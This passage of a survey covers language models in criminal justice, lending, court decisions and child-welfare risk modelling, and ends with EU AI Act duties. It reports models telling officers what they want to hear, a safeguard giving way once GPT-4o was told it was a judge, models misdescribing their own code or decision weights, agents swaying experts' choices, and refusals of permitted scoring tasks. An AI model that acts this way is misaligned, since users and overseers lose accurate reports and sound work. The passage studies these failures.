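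The researchers then instructed the models to ignore protected characteristics and to treat discrimination as illegal. This instruction had worked well on Claude 2.0 in Anthropic's discrimination test. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Mistral became more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black ones. Llama predicted far fewer new arrests and became less accurate for almost every group.

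A model can shrink racial gaps by flagging hardly anyone, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's model did under demographic parity. Testers who add a fairness instruction should therefore also check accuracy and how many people the model flags.

The instruction also led to more refusals, especially for Black and Hispanic defendants. One GPT-4o refusal was a long statement that the model could not predict future behaviour without more context. That is a reasonable response in a single case, but if refusals are more common for some groups, a court using the model would more often lack predictions for defendants in those groups.

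Irrelevant information also affected the predictions. GPT-4o and Llama generally predicted fewer new arrests when Mallari and colleagues added a photograph to the description. A blank placeholder image had nearly the same effect, so the models were responding mostly to the presence of an image rather than to the face in it.

Making a model argue both sides may produce steadier predictions. In *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026), small open models played a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge before predicting whether a young offender would be arrested again within three years. The debate gave more consistent results than single prompts and left a full transcript for people to inspect. But the models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy, as developers would want from an honest assistant. The task also left little room for skill, since predicting no new arrest for everyone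 would have been right 72% of the time and the best standard statistical model reached 76%.

### Police paperwork

Police in England and Wales are trying language models on paperwork that others use to make decisions. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that forces could give to these tools within five years, many already in trials. The tasks include drafting witness statements, filling in domestic abuse risk forms and writing the case summary that prosecutors receive before a charging decision.

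In a Hertfordshire trial, a tool called ADA turned interviews into witness statements. One statement described a woman as "of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. If a detail like this reaches court, a defence lawyer can use it to attack an honest witness, or it can go unnoticed and make a weak case look stronger.

Alignment training can damage evidence. A model that avoids offensive language may leave out or soften a witness's swearing, although the exact words may be needed to prove an offence. Local dialect may confuse a transcription tool. Hofmann and colleagues note that people have already misheard or wrongly transcribed speakers of African American English in criminal cases. Rewriting a statement in standard English would hide the dialect from a model that reads it later, but the statement would no longer be in the witness's own words.

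An error in a case summary may never be challenged at trial. Calder and colleagues cite figures showing that 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea, after which the prosecution can rely on the summary at sentencing. If a model drew the summary from a statement that another model had written, the judge could sentence someone partly for something that no witness said. An error or bias in a risk form could also help send someone to prison unnecessarily or lead officials to release someone dangerous.

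A similar mistake has already contributed to a public decision. In 2025, the authorities banned fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, partly because of inaccurate police intelligence. West Midlands Police's chief constable later told a parliamentary committee that an erroneous result about a match against West Ham had come from Microsoft's Copilot. The force had previously understood that it came from a Google search.

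A model may also tell officers what they want to hear, which is a less visible danger. Reward models can favour agreement with the user, and here the user is an officer who may already suspect someone. If the officer asks for a summary that highlights signs of intent, a helpful model will look for them. The suspect is a third party who never sees the request. Calder and colleagues do not measure this effect, but they warn that the wording of a prompt can skew the result and that a court may ask whose version of events a statement reflects.

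The reoffending experiments give some indirect evidence that an officer's hunch could influence a model's answer. When Mallari and colleagues added the online workers' predictions to the prompt, the models' answers moved towards them, and it made little difference whether the prompt attributed the predictions to experts or laypeople. This made the models more accurate because the predictions contained useful information, but a hunch could have the same influence without containing any. GPT-4o also refused most requests with photographs until the researchers told it that it was a judge, which suggests that a claim of official authority can weaken a safeguard.

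A police force could test for this by giving a tool the same interview twice, once with a note that the officer believes the witness and once with a note that the officer doubts them. If the summaries differ in more than wording, the tool is adding the officer's opinion to the evidence. Defence lawyers would need the prompts and drafts to find this in a real case. In the Hertfordshire trial, officers had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement they produced with ADA, which created more work for them and for prosecutors.

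## Language models asked to decide as a court or a bank has decided

When a language model drafts a case summary, a judge still decides the case, but some institutions are giving models a larger role. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for resolving disputes. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by law professor Eric Posner. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

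A court needs a model that applies its law, but human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Most people might prefer a ruling for a tenant who has just lost a job, even if the lease clearly lets the landlord keep the deposit. A bank also needs a model that applies its own lending policy, which may differ from another bank's.

### Specification and assurance

*Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence* (Winter, Hollman and Manheim, 2023) treats the use of advanced AI in courts as a value-alignment problem. It addresses how to make a judicial AI follow whatever goals and values a court has chosen, not which ones the court should choose. The paper borrows the ideas of specification (stating what the system should do) and assurance (making sure the system does it) from AI safety research. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) divides alignment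 in much the same way.

Suppose a traffic court wants a model to lower fines for people who can't afford them. If its engineers define these people as those with a low declared income, a rich student with no salary will pay very little, which is a failure of specification. Even with a better definition, an update might make the model stop taking drivers' children into account. For assurance, the court could regularly test the model on old cases with known answers and keep the power to switch it off.

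Translating law for a machine involves choices. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), researchers had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into formal logic, then searched for cases in which two versions gave different verdicts. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans law-enforcement systems that sort people by race from biometric data, and legal commentators disagree about this too. A court that adopted either version would settle the question without hearing any argument on it.

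A more serious objection concerns judicial independence. An ordinary assistant has a principal who can correct it, but judges must be free to rule against the government that pays them. Whoever writes an AI judge's specification and runs its tests could change its rulings in every future case at once, which no ministry can do with a thousand human judges. Better alignment would increase that power. Winter had already warned in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* that advanced AI may threaten judicial independence and that it is unclear how to protect it. Putting senior judges in charge of the system would keep the government out, but it would give those judges control over decisions that other judges now make independently.

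### Judging compared with alignment

Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judging and alignment share a structure. A judge with a new case looks for patterns in statutes and earlier rulings and extends them to the new facts, much as a language model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. When these patterns support several answers, a judge chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle, and developers use alignment training to make a model's choice reflect values such as fairness.

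Caputo pairs two theories of law with two alignment methods. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that make the best sense of the law as a whole, which resembles training a model on written principles. Cass Sunstein describes judges as reasoning by analogy between cases, which resembles giving a model decided examples. If a park bans vehicles, a model using principles would decide whether to allow an electric scooter based on the ban's purpose, while a model using cases would decide based on whether the scooter is more like a bicycle that a court allowed or a moped that it didn't.

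One objection is that training data shows a model only how often courts have applied a rule, not whether the rule has authority. When a supreme court overturns a rule that 500 earlier judgments applied, lower courts must follow the one new ruling. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, an argument against AI judges, also distinguishes predicting text from applying legal norms. But a court can put the new ruling in the prompt, and recent models are good at following it.

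A judge's official reasons for a ruling may also differ from the judge's actual reasons, and this objection is harder to answer. Posner calls it the "paradox of the official story". If a judge feels sorry for a defendant but writes a conventional legal justification, a model trained on the opinion learns only the justification. Caputo's comparison relies on past rulings to show how judges decide, but those rulings may mostly show how judges explain their decisions. But the outcomes are also on record, and researchers can use them to estimate what a court gave weight to.

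### Measuring agreement with an institution

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, do this by turning each case into a list of factors and fitting a regression to the institution's decisions, much as Wang and colleagues did with models' hiring choices. Each factor gets a weight, which shows how strongly it pushed decisions towards yes or no. Weller and Barkett then have a language model decide the same cases and fit a regression to its decisions. To compare the two lists of weights, they take the cosine between them:

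cos = (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + …) / (√(c₁² + c₂² + …) × √(m₁² + m₂² + …))

The c's are the institution's weights and the m's are the model's. A cosine of 1 means the two sets of weights have the same proportions, and −1 means they are exactly opposed.

Suppose a court decides whether a trial was unfair by considering a long delay, no access to a lawyer and a biased judge, with weights of 2, 2 and 1. If a model's weights are 1, 2 and 2, the numerator of the cosine is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. The square root of the sum of the squared weights is 3 for both the court and the model, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. Another model has weights of 2, −1 and −2. Its numerator is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so its cosine is 0. This model agrees with the court about delay but treats a biased judge as a sign of a fair trial.

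The cosine compares only the weights, not how readily each decision-maker answers yes overall, so a model could score 1 and still classify far too many trials as unfair.

### The right to a fair trial

Weller and Barkett first used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which had found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case as 45 yes-or-no features, covering matters such as delay, legal representation and the integrity of the tribunal.

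Ten models then decided the cases without further guidance. Their cosine similarity to the court's weights ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted which models would do well. Models closer to the court's weights also reached the court's verdict more often.

Next, the researchers told the models which factors the court treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators. GPT-5.4-nano's cosine rose to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from −0.06 to about 0.63. Most of the other changes were not statistically significant, and models that already matched the court had little room to improve. Showing models how their own weights differed from the court's was less reliable. It helped Claude Haiku but cut Grok 4.1 Fast's cosine from 0.84 to about 0.50.

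The large gains show that a court can steer some models with a paragraph of instructions. The researchers scored the models against the weights described in those instructions, so the gains don't show that the models understood the law any better.

Those weights also capture only part of the court's reasoning. Given one case with a violation and one without, the regression on the court's decisions rates the violation higher about 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A judgment may depend on how several facts combine, or on something that none of the 45 features records. A model that took these into account could get a low cosine because its reasoning differs from an incomplete description of the court's.

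Another awkward result is that GPT-5.4-mini, which coded the cases, scored highest. If it was more likely to code a feature as present in trials it would judge unfair, its own judgments would have affected the weights that Weller and Barkett attribute to the court. This can't fully explain the scores, since Grok, from another company, scored almost the same, and GPT-5.4-nano, from the same company, scored lowest. Having lawyers or a different model recode a sample would show how much the choice of coder matters.

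### The bank's policy

The second test used a dataset of 1,000 German consumer loans, published in 1994, that labels each borrower a good or bad credit risk. Weller and Barkett treat the labels as the bank's decisions. If the labels partly reflect who repaid, the weights describe how borrowers behaved as well as how the bank decided.

They evaluated five models on 600 cases, half of which were good credit risks. The table shows the models' results without guidance, next to their results for the court.

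| | Cosine with court | Cosine with bank | Accuracy on loans | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | −0.03 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | −0.04 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | −0.25 | 44.2% | 50.5% |

A bank that rejected everyone would be right 50% of the time on these cases, so none of the models was of much use. A simple regression reached 71.5% accuracy. Each model's decisions could be predicted very well by a regression fitted to them, so each model had a fairly consistent policy, but it differed from the bank's. The models' accuracy figures look much alike, but an applicant's chances would have depended mainly on which model the bank bought.

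Writing out the bank's weights helped only slightly, and no cosine rose above 0.21. After the researchers told Grok that it approved fewer people than the bank had, it approved 99.5%.

The models adopted some of the bank's policy. Their average relative weight on checking account status rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and their weight on loan length rose from 0.06 to 0.18. But the bank had also given weight to protected attributes, with 0.16 on sex and marital status and 0.13 on being a foreign worker, about as much as on housing or property. After reading the instructions, four of the five models gave less weight to foreign-worker status, and Grok's weight stayed the same. GPT-5.4-mini's weight fell from 0.12 to 0.02. Because the weights are relative, a rise in one lowers the others, but too little to explain that drop. The average weight on sex and marital status barely changed.

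This resistance may be desirable, because faithfully copying the bank would have reproduced what was probably discrimination, which could be illegal for a lender today. If a model follows the bank's guidance on loan length but not on nationality, its alignment training may be working as intended.

Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models were resisting discrimination or were just poor at adopting the bank's policy. The selective pattern favours resistance, and the very low accuracy suggests that inability also contributed. A test with an equally unfamiliar but harmless factor, such as whether the applicant has a telephone, could help distinguish the two explanations.

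Useful resistance may not show in a model's statements about its decisions. Claude called foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, although its decisions gave the attribute little weight. A bank that read only these statements would think the model discriminated more than it did. Another model's statements could understate its discrimination, so a bank has to check the decisions themselves.

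### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-4o with human judges by repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run first on 31 US federal judges and then on 91 law students. Participants decided a war-crimes appeal by a military leader who had supplied an army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether a conviction required him to have specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

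Half the participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, and half received one that supported overturning it. In one version of the case, the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war. In the other, he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude was meant to be legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations of precedent and attitude 25 times. The percentages below are calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

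| Convictions upheld | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Precedent supports defendant | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |

Sympathy strongly affected the judges but had no significant effect on the students or GPT-4o. None of the judges mentioned it in their written reasons, which supports Posner's point about the official story. Precedent moved the students and GPT-4o in the expected direction, but the judges upheld more convictions when precedent favoured the defendant, an odd result that may be due to the small sample.

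Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it applies the law and ignores everything else. This slightly overstates how closely it follows the law, since it upheld three quarters of convictions even when precedent supported overturning them. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have learned from its training data that appeals courts usually uphold convictions.

Prompts did not make GPT-4o decide like the judges. When Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy, its answer mentioned the defendant's good deeds but gave them no weight. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules, it gave policy reasons for the same result. When they asked it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar, sympathy did affect its answers, which they present as more like a human judge. But by their description, this version agreed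 with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the reverse of what the judges did.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on six newer models, and all but GPT-4.1 came closer to the students than to the judges. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students by about 33 percentage points on average and from the judges by about 60, so it was not especially close to either. Sympathetic details swayed Llama 4 Scout's decisions. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed these details because it received summaries of the longest documents, but the details were in the facts and briefs, which it received in full.

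### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War-crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary case in *Silicon Formalism*. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had previously given the case to 61 federal judges. A woman suffered severe injuries while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

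Some participants sat in Wyoming, where a clear rule requires courts to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived. By that reading, the judges applied the correct law 52% of the time, while GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o scored 90% and GPT-4.1 scored 50%.

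Carelessness alone does not explain how the judges decided. Only 31% applied the Kansas cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases, and they avoided it more often under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran think many wanted the injured woman to receive full compensation. They also doubt that South Dakota law always requires the law of the shared home state, because its standard lists several other considerations. If they are right, some of the decisions counted as errors were legitimate uses of discretion, and GPT-5's perfect score shows only that it always chose the answer the experimenters counted as correct.

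Courts and models can disagree even about whether a legal text leaves room for discretion. Scher (2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo on eight federal appeals cases and found that it disagreed with the court in four of them about whether a text was ambiguous. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but a court using a newer model would need to run the same check.

### Which behaviour should a court want?

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and few people would want students as judges. This argument is weak. Students' inexperience with witnesses, procedure and the consequences of rulings is a good reason not to appoint them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to ignore a defendant's charm.

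On the war-crimes appeal, a court should prefer the behaviour of the students and GPT-4o. The defendant's remorse hardly changes whether the law covers what he did, though it may be a good reason for a shorter sentence. A judge might treat it as evidence of his intent at the time, but none of the judges wrote this. When sympathy affects a ruling and the judge doesn't say so, two people who did the same thing can get different verdicts, and neither side can appeal against the unstated reason.

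The car accident case is less simple. The judges were not alone in disliking the Kansas cap, which the state's Supreme Court struck down in 2019, after the experiment. But that court acted openly and gave a constitutional reason that other lawyers could examine and dispute. A judge who quietly picks Nebraska law to avoid the cap helps one plaintiff but leaves the cap in place for the next.

A court has good reason to want GPT-5's consistency when a rule is clear, but that consistency can hide a real choice when the law leaves one. All 25 runs gave the same answer in each South Dakota scenario, and a court reading them might never learn that a reasonable judge could disagree. In such cases, a model that sets out both readings and leaves the decision to a person would serve the court better. Posner also wants a person to decide close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about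 it."

A court must also choose whether a model should match its past decisions or the law. Weller and Barkett's cosine measures the match with past decisions. If they had included the defendant's likeability among the factors in the war-crimes appeal, a model would have scored higher by favouring likeable defendants, as the judges did. The bank's weights on sex and nationality raise the same problem.

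Training a model on past decisions could build in such habits, and the model might not reproduce them well. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (*Fair Like Us?*, 2026) trained two models on people's judgements about whether a division of goods was fair. The models mostly learned to give the most common answer rather than reflect how much people disagreed. A model trained this way on a few hundred of a court's rulings might leave out the views of dissenting judges, including some that a later court would have adopted.

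## Language models that write the risk model

A language model can shape decisions by writing the code for a conventional predictor. Its influence is then harder to notice than when a court or bank asks it for decisions directly. An analyst at a child-welfare agency might give it the agency's records, ask for a model that predicts which children are at risk, and install the result in the hotline workers' software. The language model reads no more files after that, but the outcome it chose as the measure of risk affects every family the software scores.

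### When help hides the risk

Suppose an agency has records on 100 families with similar files. Caseworkers helped 80 of them, and 8 of those (10%) came to harm. The other 20 received no help, and 10 of those (50%) came to harm. The overall rate of harm is therefore 18%. But a hotline worker deciding whether to open an investigation needs to know how likely the next such family is to come to harm without help, and the best estimate of that is 50%.

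This problem is called decision dependency because the recorded outcomes depend on past decisions. The agency has an outcome for every family, so the problem is easier to overlook than selective labels, where some outcomes are missing.

The error can also rank families in the wrong order. Suppose another 100 families have a different kind of file, and 25 of them came to harm while none received help. A model trained on all the records rates this second group as riskier, at 25% against 18%. If the agency moves its 80 places to the second group, 50 families in the first group will come to harm, plus about 5 of the 20 in the second group who still get no help. The total rises from 43 to about 55, even if the help never fails.

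*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) found a similar pattern in child-welfare data. A model fitted to recorded outcomes placed more high-risk cases among those that social workers had screened out without opening an investigation than in any other group. An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the mistake. In the example, a correct model predicts 50% and the record shows 18%, so a tester who compared the two would reject the model.

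### The quantity the agency needs

X is the set of facts in a family's file, and T is the past decision (1 if the family received help, 0 if it didn't). Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome the family would have had without help. The hotline worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome that families with the same file would have if none of them received help. A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], which averages the outcomes of families who received help with those of families who didn't.

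The simplest repair is to train only on families that received no help:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step requires conditional ignorability, which means that among families with the same file, the decision to help was unrelated to how they would have fared without help. The records must also include some families who received no help for every kind of file, or the model has no data on how such families fare without it. The second step is safe because, for a family who received no help, the recorded outcome is the outcome without help.

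Suppose hotline workers also sent help when the caller sounded frightened, which the file doesn't record. The 80 families they helped might have had a 70% risk without help. The true risk without help for all 100 families would then be 66%, but a model trained on the other 20 still estimates 50%. If workers instead favoured families willing to cooperate, and those families had only a 20% risk without help, the true figure would be 26%. The records alone are consistent with anything from 10% to 90%.

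Sometimes the missing fact is in the records, but the finished model is not allowed to use it. If race influenced both past decisions and outcomes, deleting it from the training data can make the assumption false. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) proposes a method that uses such facts in training but does not need them when the model scores a new family.

### Testing the code that models write

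Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models deal with decision dependency when an analyst doesn't mention it. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic three prediction tasks: whether someone would report a child to the hotline again within six months, patients' healthcare costs, and jobseekers' earnings. The intended target in each task was the outcome without the intervention, which was an investigation, a care-management programme and job training, respectively.

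Every prompt described the data, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code. The seven versions ranged from no guidance to full instructions, which gave the formula for the target, the ignorability assumption and the records to train on. Each model answered each version 30 times per dataset.

The researchers accepted three solutions. The code could train the model only on people who did not receive the intervention. It could train the model on everyone, with the decision to intervene as an input, and set that input to "no intervention" when predicting. It could also give people without the intervention more weight where they were rare. In the example, each of the 20 families without help would count five times, so the 10 that came to harm would count as 50 out of 100.

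The table shows how often the code estimated the intended quantity. Zhang and Coston tested the six earlier models in August and the five newer ones in September.

| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No guidance | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Short description of the setting | Earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Short description of the setting | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
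| Full instructions | Earlier | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full instructions | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six earlier models, scored all the responses, including its own. Nobody ran the code. The scores look reliable on this measure because they matched an author's scores for 104 of 105 responses in the main check on newer models.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Without guidance, the newer models wrote 34 correct child-welfare responses, of which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24 and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote none. With the short description, three of the earlier models were right in 89 of 90 child-welfare responses and the other three in 2 of 90.

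Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because the employment data come from a job-training study famous in research on cause and effect. The healthcare data are well known too, and the newer models named related studies in about a quarter of their healthcare responses. But those data are best known for showing that cost is a poor proxy for health, which is a different problem.

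The 2% for healthcare is also less serious than it sounds. Only 0.9% of those patients had joined the programme, so leaving them out would barely change most predictions. In the child-welfare data, by contrast, workers had investigated about half the cases, and an investigation lowered the average risk of another report from 30% to 10%. A model trained on all those cases would estimate the average risk at about 20% instead of 30%. The researchers generated these records and made the effect of an investigation twice as large as an estimate from real records, so the error in a real agency might be smaller.

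### Mentioning the problem without fixing it

When the newer models were given no guidance, 57% of their child-welfare responses explained that screening affects the recorded outcomes but included code that didn't correct for it. The figure was 40% for healthcare and 14% for employment. Of GPT-6 Astra's 30 child-welfare responses, 28 mentioned the problem and none fixed it.

Of the 86 child-welfare responses with this mismatch, 63 included an explicit warning that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. One employment response stated, "This model predicts outcomes under the historical mix of enrollment and non-enrollment." An analyst who reads such a warning can ask for a correction, but the warning does not appear with the score of 18% that a hotline worker later sees.

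The earlier models described their code less accurately. When the prompt described the setting, 8.1% of their responses claimed to estimate the intended quantity but contained the wrong code or misdescribed it, compared with 0.15% for the newer models. One such response contained code that trained the model on every case, but described the model as ranking children by their risk "if a case were not screened in".

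Asking a model to check its own work may not help much. In a follow-up with the earlier models, Zhang and Coston asked each model how confident it was that its choice of training records avoided the problem. The model could answer "not applicable" if its code did nothing to avoid it. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model answered "not applicable" when asked for a percentage but gave a level of confidence when offered categories such as "somewhat confident".

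### Values, knowledge or a vague request?

The newer models mentioned the problem in 80% of child-welfare responses and almost always fixed it after a short description, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain much of their failure. It may explain more of the small earlier models' failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano never wrote correct child-welfare code from the short description, but always did when the prompt specified which records to use.

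The wording of the request partly explains the error. It asked for a model of the column "re_referred", and training on every row is a literal answer. But according to the request, the predictions would inform future screening decisions, and investigated families had been referred for counselling and home visits. Opus 5.5 usually inferred the intended quantity from this. An agency would expect a competent statistician to do the same, or to ask. A language model that notes the flaw but still delivers the wrong predictor also falls short of the 2021 standard for a helpful assistant.

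The models show little sign of bad values in the ordinary sense. GPT-5.6 Sol even declined to score individual children in 43 responses, citing concerns about ranking families. But this ethical caution did not help it do the task correctly. When it wrote a predictor without guidance in the main child-welfare test, it estimated the wrong quantity all 20 times. For the newer models, the failure is best described as not acting on the purpose of a request they understood. Following the user's intentions is part of value alignment, though this failure has little to do with moral principles.

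The short description worked partly because it contained more than the intended use. It included the statement that "screening may have protective effects" and a note that the code could use the screening decision in training but not when scoring new cases. These details named the problem and hinted at the solution, which was enough for a model that had already learned the method. Zhang and Coston didn't test a description of the intended use without these hints, and an analyst who has never heard of decision dependency is unlikely to include them.

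Models given precise instructions tend to follow them without mentioning the assumptions behind the method. When the prompt told models only to train on people who had not received the intervention, nearly all of them did so, but the newer models named an assumption in just 21% of correct responses and the earlier ones in 2.4%. The analyst would get the right code with no hint that a frightened caller's voice could make its estimates wrong.

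### Analysts tend to follow the agent

All this matters less if analysts catch the mistakes. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an AI agent still decide what to measure and how to interpret the evidence. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with problems like decision dependency, analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme.

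The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

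Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report 92% for the outcome measure, the choice closest to the one in the child-welfare task. The agent's positions on the four choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's position on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

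Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial can't show how many experts would have accepted a predictor of the wrong quantity. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. Caseworkers' analysts might resist more. But the participants were specialists, and many agencies have none, so their staff might resist less.

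Working with the agent also had clear benefits. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The trial didn't randomize who worked with AI, so this comparison is less secure than the main result, but the difference is large. An agency that banned such tools might avoid one kind of error but make many others.

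Reviewing the final report may not catch a bad choice. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents different personas and found that they often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in line with their personas' beliefs. A majority of independent human experts still approved 78% of the reports. For a risk model, Zhang and Coston recommend checking the code itself, including which records the model trains on, how it weights them and how it produces predictions. They haven't tested this checklist in a real agency.

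The agent could also raise the choice before writing any code. Turner suggests instructing it to make such choices explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. In the child-welfare task, it could ask whether the agency wants the risk under past practice or the risk without an investigation, which an analyst could answer without ever having heard of decision dependency.

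### Proxies and the decision to build

Zhang and Coston chose decision dependency partly because code can fix it, at least when the assumptions hold. A faulty proxy is harder to fix. Even correct code for the healthcare task predicts cost rather than health, and a further report to the hotline is an imperfect measure of harm to a child. The 99% to 100% success rate with full instructions therefore applies to only one part of choosing what to predict.

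The instructions also settle whether an employment service gives training to the people with the worst prospects without it or to those who would gain the most from it, a choice that an agency might want to debate. Zhang and Coston assumed the first rule. If training would raise one person's expected earnings from $10,000 to $11,000 and another's from $15,000 to $25,000, that rule picks the first person, even though the second would gain more.

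Even if a predictor is valid, an agency may be wrong to use it. Zhang and Coston point to concerns about surveillance and institutional power in child welfare, and ask analysts to discuss possible harms with the people affected. They advise taking a model's ethical objections seriously but not relying on the model to raise them. None of the newer models declined the child-welfare task, so an agency that got a refusal from GPT-5.6 Sol in August could have got the code from any of them in September.

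## The EU AI Act: rules for models and rules for uses

An agency can't rely on a language model to object to a bad predictor, but it may have a legal duty to check the predictor itself. In the European Union, such duties come from *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, which has separate rules for models and for uses. The rules for models apply to companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, regardless of how customers use them. The rules for uses apply to tasks such as ranking job applicants, whether with a chatbot or a purpose-built scoring model. Article 3(1) covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, so a points formula that people wrote entirely by hand falls outside the Act, however much it affects a defendant.

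### Duties on models, duties on uses

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires its developer to evaluate it, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 51 presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

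The rules for uses begin with a list of high-risk systems, Annex III. Entry 4(a) covers recruitment, and entry 6(d) covers estimates of whether someone will offend or reoffend. Entry 8(a) covers systems that help judges interpret facts and law, for which the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives software that drafts judgments as an example. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has these main duties:

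- **Data (Article 10).** The provider must state what its data "are supposed to measure and represent", and look for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.
- **Records (Article 12).** The system must log its operation automatically.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it. They must also know that people tend to trust automated advice too much.
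- **Accuracy (Article 15).** The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions.

An employer that uses "stayed a year" as a proxy for "does the job well" would have to write that assumption down. But none of these articles sets a minimum score or a maximum gap between groups. A model like Amazon's could predict past recruiters' decisions very accurately, and only the separate search for bias would reveal the problem.

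The European Commission's *Employment* page counts a tool that sorts candidates into "high fit" and "low fit" as high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. Software that schedules interviews or only organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV falls outside the recruitment entry. High-risk duties therefore apply to the call-centre applicant's chatbot when a recruiter uses it to rank the applicant's file, but not when it writes a covering letter. These examples are only guidance, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

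### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

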